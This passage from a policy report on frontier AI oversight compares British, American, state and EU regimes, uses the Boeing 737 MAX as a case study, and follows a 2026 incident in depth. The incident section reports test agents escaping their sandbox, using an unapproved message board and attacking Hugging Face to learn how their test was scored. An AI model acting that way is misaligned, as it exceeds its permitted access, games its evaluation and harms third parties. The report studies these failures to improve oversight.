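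A more basic weakness of the British arrangement than the lack of compulsory access is that the regulators the institute supplements are not responsible for deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release. A minister told a committee in February 2026 that the institute complements the existing regulatory regimes and often talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Those regimes mostly deal with particular uses of AI. In a written answer that April, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the government's view that regulators should handle the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, calls this a gap and wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research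 group* (2026). By the definitions used so far, this is a missing check rather than deference, because nobody has given Ofcom the decision.

### The American centre

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes its present mandate on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre is industry's main point of contact in government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps them write voluntary standards, and leads unclassified tests for dangers to national security such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so the same small office that tests the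 companies' models also defends their interests abroad.

CAISI's access to models depends on contracts with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. It also said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the administration's priorities.

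The centre's $10 million came out of $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI research and measurement, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal from members of Congress. IFP, a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. Even at $15 million, it has about a sixth of the British institute's money, and it oversees an industry that is mostly American. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising the centre's funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could say exactly what the centre would need, FedScoop reported.

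Its leadership has been unstable too. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, lasted four days as its head in April 2026, and the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to a letter from Khanna (2026), a member of Congress, to the commerce secretary. The head of NIST has also run the centre since then. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, was already asking why the centre's evaluations had stopped appearing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some observers told ABC News that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

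Much of the federal checking happens elsewhere and in secret. The Federation of American Scientists explains that under the executive order of June 2026, participating developers let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause saying that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. The detailed framework followed in August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to it, but the administration kept the text private, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or what thresholds apply. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September.

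Although the system was voluntary, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre was only peripherally involved in these decisions, and attributes the controls on Anthropic to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers. The people who could stop a release worked outside the body with the testing expertise, a separation that Rosenbacke and colleagues found in AI governance generally.

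American officials and companies each describe the other as the party that should act. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), a White House official says that the companies have the most expertise and have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models" if they think the danger is that serious. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Mutual deference would be expected to produce statements like these, but they do not show that either side has done less as a result. OpenAI can want a stronger public check and still run its own tests in full.

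### What the authority learns from each law

Some laws no longer leave disclosure to goodwill. They differ greatly in how much information reaches the authority from anyone other than the developer.

| Law | What the developer supplies | What someone else supplies | Do officials test models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Reports from employees and the public | No |
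| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework and incident reports | No required outside audit | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Safety framework and incident reports | A yearly audit from 2028, by an auditor the developer retains | No |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Safety framework, a report on each model, incident reports | Outside evaluations, with exceptions, and alerts from a panel of scientists | They can, since August 2026 |

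California's law applies its fullest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new or substantially changed model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any. A developer that writes a vague framework has less to comply with, but one that lies about its risks or breaks its own promises faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Officials can now enforce commitments that companies could previously drop without penalty.

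The most useful part of the law may be its least visible requirement, that large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. Outsiders know least about these risks, because a company may use a model for months before anyone else has access to it. But the developer conducts the assessment and writes the summary, and it can propose another reasonable schedule instead of reporting every three months. The office, which ordinarily prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods, would struggle to notice if a well-written summary left out an important test.

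Incident reports should be harder for developers to shape because they describe actual events. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours, though a shorter deadline helps only if the event qualifies as reportable. New York will also place supervision in its Department of Financial Services, which has experience demanding records from companies with large legal departments.

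According to LawAI, a legal research institute, all three states define a critical safety incident in the same words, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk is materially higher. LawAI considers it far from clear that OpenAI had to report the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. If a developer can reasonably conclude that an agent's break-in at another company is not reportable, the states will hear about many warning signs only when the developer chooses to report them.

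California has one reporting channel that bypasses company management. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, and it lets members of the public report incidents too. An employee can reveal omissions in a published account that reading it would not show. But such reports depend on someone knowing about a problem and taking a personal risk, so they cannot replace routine inspection.

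Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the law as the first state law to do so. But the developer hires the auditor, an arrangement that went badly wrong when plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors. The law also creates a new risk of deference inside government, because officials who receive a clean audit may see no reason to read the developer's documents closely themselves.

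Europe's system has the most independent sources of information. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable general-purpose models, to evaluate those models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission could have demanded documents about OpenAI's July incident. American legislators had to send the company 23 questions instead, and its reply did not include the logs, The Next Web (2026) reported.

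The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means. Under Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests, and must give them enough access, information and time. The developer chooses these evaluators, and the AI Office receives their reports, which the developer does not write, as part of the developer's report on the model.

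A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, but could not appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

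Both exceptions have good reasons. Repeating every test on a slightly weaker version of the same model would waste the time of scarce experts, and there may be nobody qualified to test for an unusual danger. But the developer makes the initial judgement in each case. The exception for similar models is more worrying, since a developer could treat a changed model as equivalent because its own quick tests found no difference. The developer must explain its reasons to the AI Office, which is better than giving no explanation, as in many system cards.

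The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are insufficient or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts. A scientific panel can alert it to dangers the developer has not reported. No American state has anything similar. The office's small evaluation unit cannot test every model thoroughly, so the power will mostly serve as a threat. That threat may be enough to make developers more careful about what they write, just as the prospect of a repeat measurement changed what Gujarat's auditors reported.

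The AI Act relies much more openly on self-assessment in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. These systems may or may not run on a frontier model. For most of them, the provider checks its own compliance, declares that the system conforms and puts the CE mark on it, without an outside certifier. Remote biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices are more likely to need outside certification. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

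### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has far more power and experience than AI regulators, but it too relies on the companies it regulates. It must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, and for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do much of that work on its behalf. Under a 2009 authorisation, a Boeing unit of about 1,500 employees checked designs against federal rules, while a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. By November 2016, four months before it certified the 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the transportation department's inspector general (*Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft*, 2020).

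The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design it acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the airflow, and it could switch on again after the pilots had corrected it.

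In October 2018 a false reading from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots lost control of both planes, and the crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA did not properly understand the MCAS software it had approved. Boeing did not send it certification documents that detailed the 2016 change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. The training officials had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one person, one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted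 him.

The FAA also did not know about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the result and did not report it, according to the House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

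The committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also described a conflict of interest, because the employees who acted for the regulator depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, had reached a similar view of the regulator in 2019. It found that nobody had presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. The description of MCAS was spread across separate documents, and the FAA knew too little about the system to judge whether to delegate the work.

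Another official review, by an expert committee that the transportation secretary had appointed, concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was effective and that delegation should continue. It recommended improvements, especially in how engineers assess systems as a whole and predict pilots' reactions. The reviews can be reconciled, because delegation can work well for familiar parts whose dangers everyone understands and still fail for a new feature that the regulator does not recognise as dangerous.

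This case was mostly one-way rather than mutual deference, combined with concealment. The FAA checked less because Boeing was checking, and nobody did the checks that the FAA left out. But there is little evidence that Boeing's engineers tested less because they expected the FAA to catch their mistakes. Boeing did point out after the first crash that the FAA had certified the aircraft, but a company can cite a regulator's approval after something goes wrong without having relied on it beforehand. One-way deference is safe only while the party doing the work does it well and reports it honestly.

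Under international agreements, other countries' regulators accept much of the FAA's work on American aircraft, so they shared its misunderstanding of MCAS. Several authorities had approved the MAX, but much of their confidence came from the same Boeing documents, so their approvals were not fully independent checks. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and European officials carried out their own review before letting it fly again.

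Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves the employees whom manufacturers choose to act on the agency's behalf, and gives them FAA advisers they can contact directly. Supervisors who interfere with these employees' work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates work on critical new design features, it must review the assumptions about human reactions.

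In 2019 the FAA took over from Boeing the job of doing the final inspection and issuing the certificate for every new MAX. It began handing back some of this work in September 2025, with the FAA and Boeing issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare Boeing's inspections with its own.

The reforms did not solve everything. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The National Transportation Safety Board found that weak FAA oversight had contributed to this manufacturing failure. A month after the accident, a group of experts commissioned by Congress reported that Boeing had made its authorised employees less likely to face interference, but that managers could still retaliate against them through their pay and their place in the order of layoffs.

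### The case for relying on developers

Developers know their models better than anyone else. They have the training records, the internal tests and the engineers who built the safeguards. A regulator that ignored all this would make worse decisions and take longer to make them. The White House official who defended self-policing had a point about expertise, whether or not self-policing is the right conclusion to draw from it.

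Governments would also struggle to hire enough people to do the work themselves. The British institute pays most of its staff no more than £145,000, and The New York Times reports that many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that ending delegation would require roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The equivalent cost for AI is unknown, but neither the US government nor the EU has funded anything close to a full second set of tests for each frontier model.

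Delegation usually works in aviation. Manufacturers' employees and other private designees perform most of the FAA's certification work, and no large American airliner crashed with heavy loss of life between February 2009 and January 2025. Self-assessment can also keep pace with a developer that changes its models every few weeks, and a company that must write down and sign its reasoning may find faults as it does so.

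Aviation's record supports delegation in AI less than it first appears to. It does not show how safe flying would have been with less delegation, and the FAA delegates within a system that AI lacks. Engineers follow detailed rules drawn from decades of accidents. Every airliner carries flight recorders, and an independent board investigates crashes and publishes its findings. The FAA can also refuse a certificate, so a manufacturer has to persuade it before selling anything. A frontier developer mostly judges its model against a standard it wrote itself, and in the three American states it can release the model without waiting for official approval.

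Expertise is also an odd reason to require less of developers, because the more a company knows that the state does not, the more easily it can leave out something important, deliberately or not, without anyone noticing. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that companies' voluntary transparency was good but depended on their goodwill, which was not enough. That objection applies less to legal duties of disclosure, which carry penalties, but a penalty for a false statement deters only companies that expect someone to discover the falsehood.

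### When the reliance is justified

The Boeing case suggests that regulators need to learn of significant changes as well as new products, because MCAS became dangerous through a change that the right officials never heard about. California requires a new report when a developer releases a substantially modified model, and the European code requires updates at least every six months for the most capable models. Between those reports, both leave the developer to decide which changes are significant. An engineer who thinks a change is minor has no reason to report it, and regulators may not know to ask about it, as was the case for some of the FAA's staff.

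Officials also need some way to check developers' reports themselves, though they do not have to repeat all the work. A few unpredictable checks can keep developers honest in the rest of their reporting, provided the people who carry them out understand what they see. Of these laws, only the EU's provides for such checks, and the staff assigned to them is small. Britain's institute has the people and equipment to test models but no right to demand them. The American centre lacks both the money and the right to demand models.

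People inside the company must be able to reach the regulator without going through their managers. Boeing's authorised employees held the crucial information, but although they nominally worked for the FAA, their careers depended on Boeing. California protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act. Neither law creates a position like the FAA's authorised representative, whose normal job includes telling the regulator about problems. Such a representative could raise doubts during the work, whereas whistleblowers usually speak after something has gone wrong.

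Who chooses the checker also matters. Congress gave the FAA a say in who acts on its behalf, but developers pick their own auditors under the Illinois law and their own evaluators under the European code. The code partly makes up for this by requiring evaluators to be qualified and independent and to have adequate access. Some proposals would have the government license private verifiers, which would at least let it exclude bad ones.

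On these criteria, the EU has the best legal basis for justified reliance, though it has barely begun to use its powers. Illinois will add regular outside review in 2028. California and New York will mostly learn what developers choose to report, though California will also learn what employees are willing to report. None of these jurisdictions requires officials to record, before a release, which of the developer's claims the authority checked and which it accepted on trust. Without that record, outsiders can't tell whether a regulator that raises no objection examined the evidence and was satisfied or never looked at it.

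## One incident followed through every layer: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

Outsiders rarely learn which of a developer's claims anyone has checked. This incident is a partial exception because it led the developer, an outside evaluator and several public officials to explain what they had and had not been watching. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when run as AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps. The test environment was supposed to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but some of them got out. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest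 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the agents' intrusion and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face was the victim of the attack and had no role in checking OpenAI's models.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed

OpenAI's staff ran the test environment, monitored it and could stop a test. In its technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, OpenAI lists several occasions when these staff saw part of the problem.

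| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet | Leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board in early July |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a cyberattack test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
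| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service | Took the service offline, closed the known holes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert, then evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved in the break-in | Stopped the tests, informed Hugging Face and told the public on 21 July |

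The responders who investigated the June alert also found the message board, more than a week before the July incident. The warning from May had stayed with the wrong team, but the information also failed to travel upwards.

The incident fell in a boundary area between research and security, like the broken signal between two departments of the steel plant. When an agent breaks the rules during a hacking test, researchers may see a model cheating, while security staff may see the odd traffic they expect from such a test. Each group could reasonably have thought the other understood the incident better, but nothing in OpenAI's account shows that either group thought this.

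OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have caught the agents sooner. They read the models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting such behaviour. An alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Responders correctly traced the June alert to the test, and the test continued.

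OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The need for clearer rules suggests that staff were unsure in June who should make the decision.

### What outside evaluators had been asked to examine

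Outside evaluators mostly tested models that OpenAI was preparing to release. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June through an API, so it could not see the environment in which OpenAI ran its own tests. The research model behind most of the attack was not planned for release, so a pre-release evaluation would not have covered it.

METR's Frontier Risk Report was a partial exception. It covered OpenAI's internal use of agents, but only in February and March 2026, before the company's agents began leaving messages for one another in May.

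Closer inspection might have helped. In March, METR spent three weeks testing at Anthropic and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the company's agent monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* counts that as the first assessment of its kind at a frontier developer. The second took place at OpenAI after the attack.

The incident also weakens METR's inference in June that OpenAI, having caught its model's overt misbehaviour, would notice worse tendencies too. OpenAI's staff noticed overt misbehaviour before the attack but did not contain it. An evaluator who relies on a developer's monitoring therefore needs to know what happens after an alert, as well as the number of alerts.

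### What governments were entitled to know

Neither the British nor the American institute had a legal right to hear about an internal test. California law requires developers to report some incidents, but Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company once opposed.

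OpenAI's reporting duty in Europe is less clear. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, writes that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch considers the incident reportable under the AI Act but warns that future ones may not be. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack. Both views could be correct if the duty arose because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. A similar attack by unreleased models alone might then go unreported.

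Whatever the duty was, the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August. OpenAI later filed a serious-incident report, the first since enforcement began, about a separate episode involving a hijacked German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Officials learned more once they could demand answers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Xinhua reports that, according to his complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

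The complaint presents one side of a dispute. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports OpenAI's spokesperson as replying that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The two totals may not count the same kinds of incident, but if they do, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

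### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI set the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to examine, mostly about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI suggested one of them, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

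All other questions were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company had investigated the incident and what it planned to change. The team also left out the events of May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

The record of missed warnings rests on OpenAI's account. The security company CrowdStrike validated key technical findings, but it was advising OpenAI and its lawyers at the time. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it. METR's independent report came out on the same day, so a hurried reader could easily assume that it vouched for OpenAI's.

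The investigators could not query the research model that had led the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. They also could not search OpenAI's data directly, so they had to ask for what they needed. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted gaps in its drafts, OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it more material, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

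METR checked whether this larger collection was complete by taking a random sample of 100 messages and trying to find the agent behind each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. This is a small example of justified reliance, because METR tested the records it got from OpenAI for gaps before using them.

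The amount of material created a more serious problem, because three people could not read it all in six days and gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that they were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the team did not notice for some time. Another described an agent's behaviour without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive.

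METR did not catch the analysis agents lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. It spot-checked their work where it could, but still had to "defer to these agents to a substantial extent". It said an investigation of this size would have been completely infeasible without them in the time available. OpenAI could have reduced this dependence by offering more time or more investigators.

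OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged, as it had in the Frontier Risk Report, that the need for good relations with developers and the worry that they might not invite investigators again had influenced some judgement calls.

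Despite these limits, the investigation added to OpenAI's account. OpenAI described agents looking up solutions online as a main cause of the incident. METR concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test would be scored, and less to steal the answers. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the agents' main motive.

### Promises of access and three dismissals

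In September, the heads of two developers promised outside evaluators much more than six days. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to having independent evaluators work inside the company on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

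Altman made his commitment on 12 September. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's response to the incident.

OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

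The three researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and he believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

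Outsiders cannot settle who is right while the evidence remains private. Only Korbak's case directly concerns contact with METR, so the three dismissals together are weak evidence that OpenAI was punishing cooperation with evaluators. The two sides also disagree about how clear OpenAI's policies were, which affects any outside assessment. OpenAI refers to clear policies, but Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the investigation was unprecedented and that internal policies were "being developed in real time".

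Both descriptions could be accurate. A company may have clear general rules on confidential information but no settled rule for employees assigned to explain an incident to outsiders. The terms METR described covered the scope of its work and what OpenAI could redact from the published report. Staff who answer an evaluator's questions also need guidance on what they may disclose in conversation, which channels to use, and whom to ask when they are unsure.

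Without such guidance, an evaluator can lose information without knowing it. METR had no direct access to OpenAI's data, so it depended on employees to find and explain records. It spoke with nine researchers in some depth. Employees who fear dismissal for disclosing too much will probably disclose less. Korbak and colleagues warn that their dismissals are already having this effect on former colleagues, though they don't measure the effect and have a stake in the dispute.

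OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in enforcing confidentiality. A developer that cannot enforce it among its own staff is unlikely to give outsiders the same access as employees. Written rules, agreed before the evaluators arrive, would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who work with the evaluators. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

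### Mutual deference or a missing check

The danger was that agents under internal test would escape and attack someone else. Nobody inside or outside OpenAI prevented this or stopped it in time, so the last condition for mutual deference is met. It is harder to show that any party did less because others were also checking.

OpenAI did less than it could have, leaving its monitors off these tests and allowing a suspicious one to continue. It attributes the incident to a test environment that it had validated and wrongly trusted, and to early signs that staff did not escalate, among other causes. It had also deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. None of these explanations involves OpenAI expecting METR or a regulator to be watching.

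METR's reliance on OpenAI's monitoring came closer to deference, but METR could not have inspected the test environment through an API even if it had been the only checker. The public bodies had no right to the information or, in the EU's case, no power to enforce one. The simpler explanation, that no outside party had the job of regularly checking OpenAI's internal tests, fits all of them better than deference does.

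Similar incidents elsewhere support this explanation. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breakouts days after OpenAI did. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites one account that puts incidents of misaligned behaviour at frontier developers in the tens of thousands. If several developers shared a gap in outside coverage and trusted their own test environments too much, that would explain the pattern without any of them having relied on another checker.

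Still, METR's pilot that spring, or the summaries of internal risks that California requires, could have led OpenAI's managers to think someone else was watching the problem. The California lawsuit may bring out records of why OpenAI left its monitors off these tests and let the June test continue. If those records include an outside review among the reasons, the case for mutual deference will be much stronger.

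## Proposals to give each party its own duties

In the summer of 2026, nobody outside OpenAI had the job of regularly checking its internal tests. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several ways to divide up the checking of frontier AI so that fewer dangers go unexamined. Most of the proposals specify who should examine a model and how much that party may see, but few specify who has to act on a bad result. If nobody has that duty, a bad result can lead to further mutual deference, because everyone who reads it can wait for someone else to act.

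### Who designs the tests and who runs them

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four ways of organising the design of AI evaluations. A government AI institute can design a test alone, which protects secrets and keeps the work independent of the developer, but costs a lot and does little to build up other evaluators. It can contract outside specialists, which adds expertise but requires coordination. Outsiders can also work independently on grants, with more freedom to experiment but less public control over quality. Finally, developers can design tests for their own models, which they know best, but they benefit from lenient tests.

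To choose among these, Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who has the necessary expertise, security clearance, money and access to the model. Among those who qualify, they look for whoever is fast and independent enough for the danger in question. A party with a conflict of interest might still do the job if a public body could tell whether its test worked.

They apply this procedure to three examples. A test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may draw on classified knowledge and needs access to the model's inner workings, so they assign it to government institutes. A test of whether a model helps people misuse unclassified biological knowledge needs neither, so they recommend that governments fund several outside groups and perhaps also require developers to design tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for tests of whether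 a model helps with cyberattacks, when those tests use only the model's ordinary inputs and outputs.

Only the test that may need classified knowledge has a single kind of party responsible for it. For the other two, outside groups and developers could each design a narrower test, expecting the other to cover the rest. Several independent designs are still valuable if they miss different things. Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that developers could be required to tell a public body which evaluations they had designed or run, and to register some safety tests in advance. An official with that information could spot a danger that nobody was testing for, which an evaluator working alone cannot do.

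Thurnherr and colleagues say that developers should arguably bear most of the cost, since they stand to gain most from the models. Institutes could negotiate access for outside groups, making those groups less dependent on contracts with the companies they test. The researchers concede that their procedure relies on estimates of how serious each danger is, which need more research and will change. The procedure also ends once someone has designed the test, and gives nobody a duty to act on the result.

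Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, also divide up the later stages. They studied nine systems for overseeing high-risk industries, nearly all of them American, and recorded who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Public bodies tended to do more of this work where failures could seriously harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive, and in industries with only a few large firms. In aviation, the state takes a large part in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the state checks only the auditors.

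By this reasoning, public bodies or auditors they appoint should run the AI tests that concern national security or require access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could handle simple benchmarks, most security audits and reviews of company governance. Regulators would guarantee access, and public money and industry fees would pay for the work.

Governments would need far more staff for this. Stein and colleagues scaled the staffing of other American regulators to an AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. The United States would have needed 600 to 900 people at the ratio for aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 at the ratio for cybersecurity in nuclear plants. The researchers call these figures rough, but even the lowest is far more than the 36 people the European Commission's evaluation unit had when its enforcement powers took effect.

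Stein and colleagues describe what governments do in nine cases but do not measure how well it works. They assume that an arrangement is effective if its auditors suit the industry's conditions. Aviation ranks high for public involvement in their comparison, yet the FAA left most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing. When officials have a role at every stage, it can be hard to see how little they examine.

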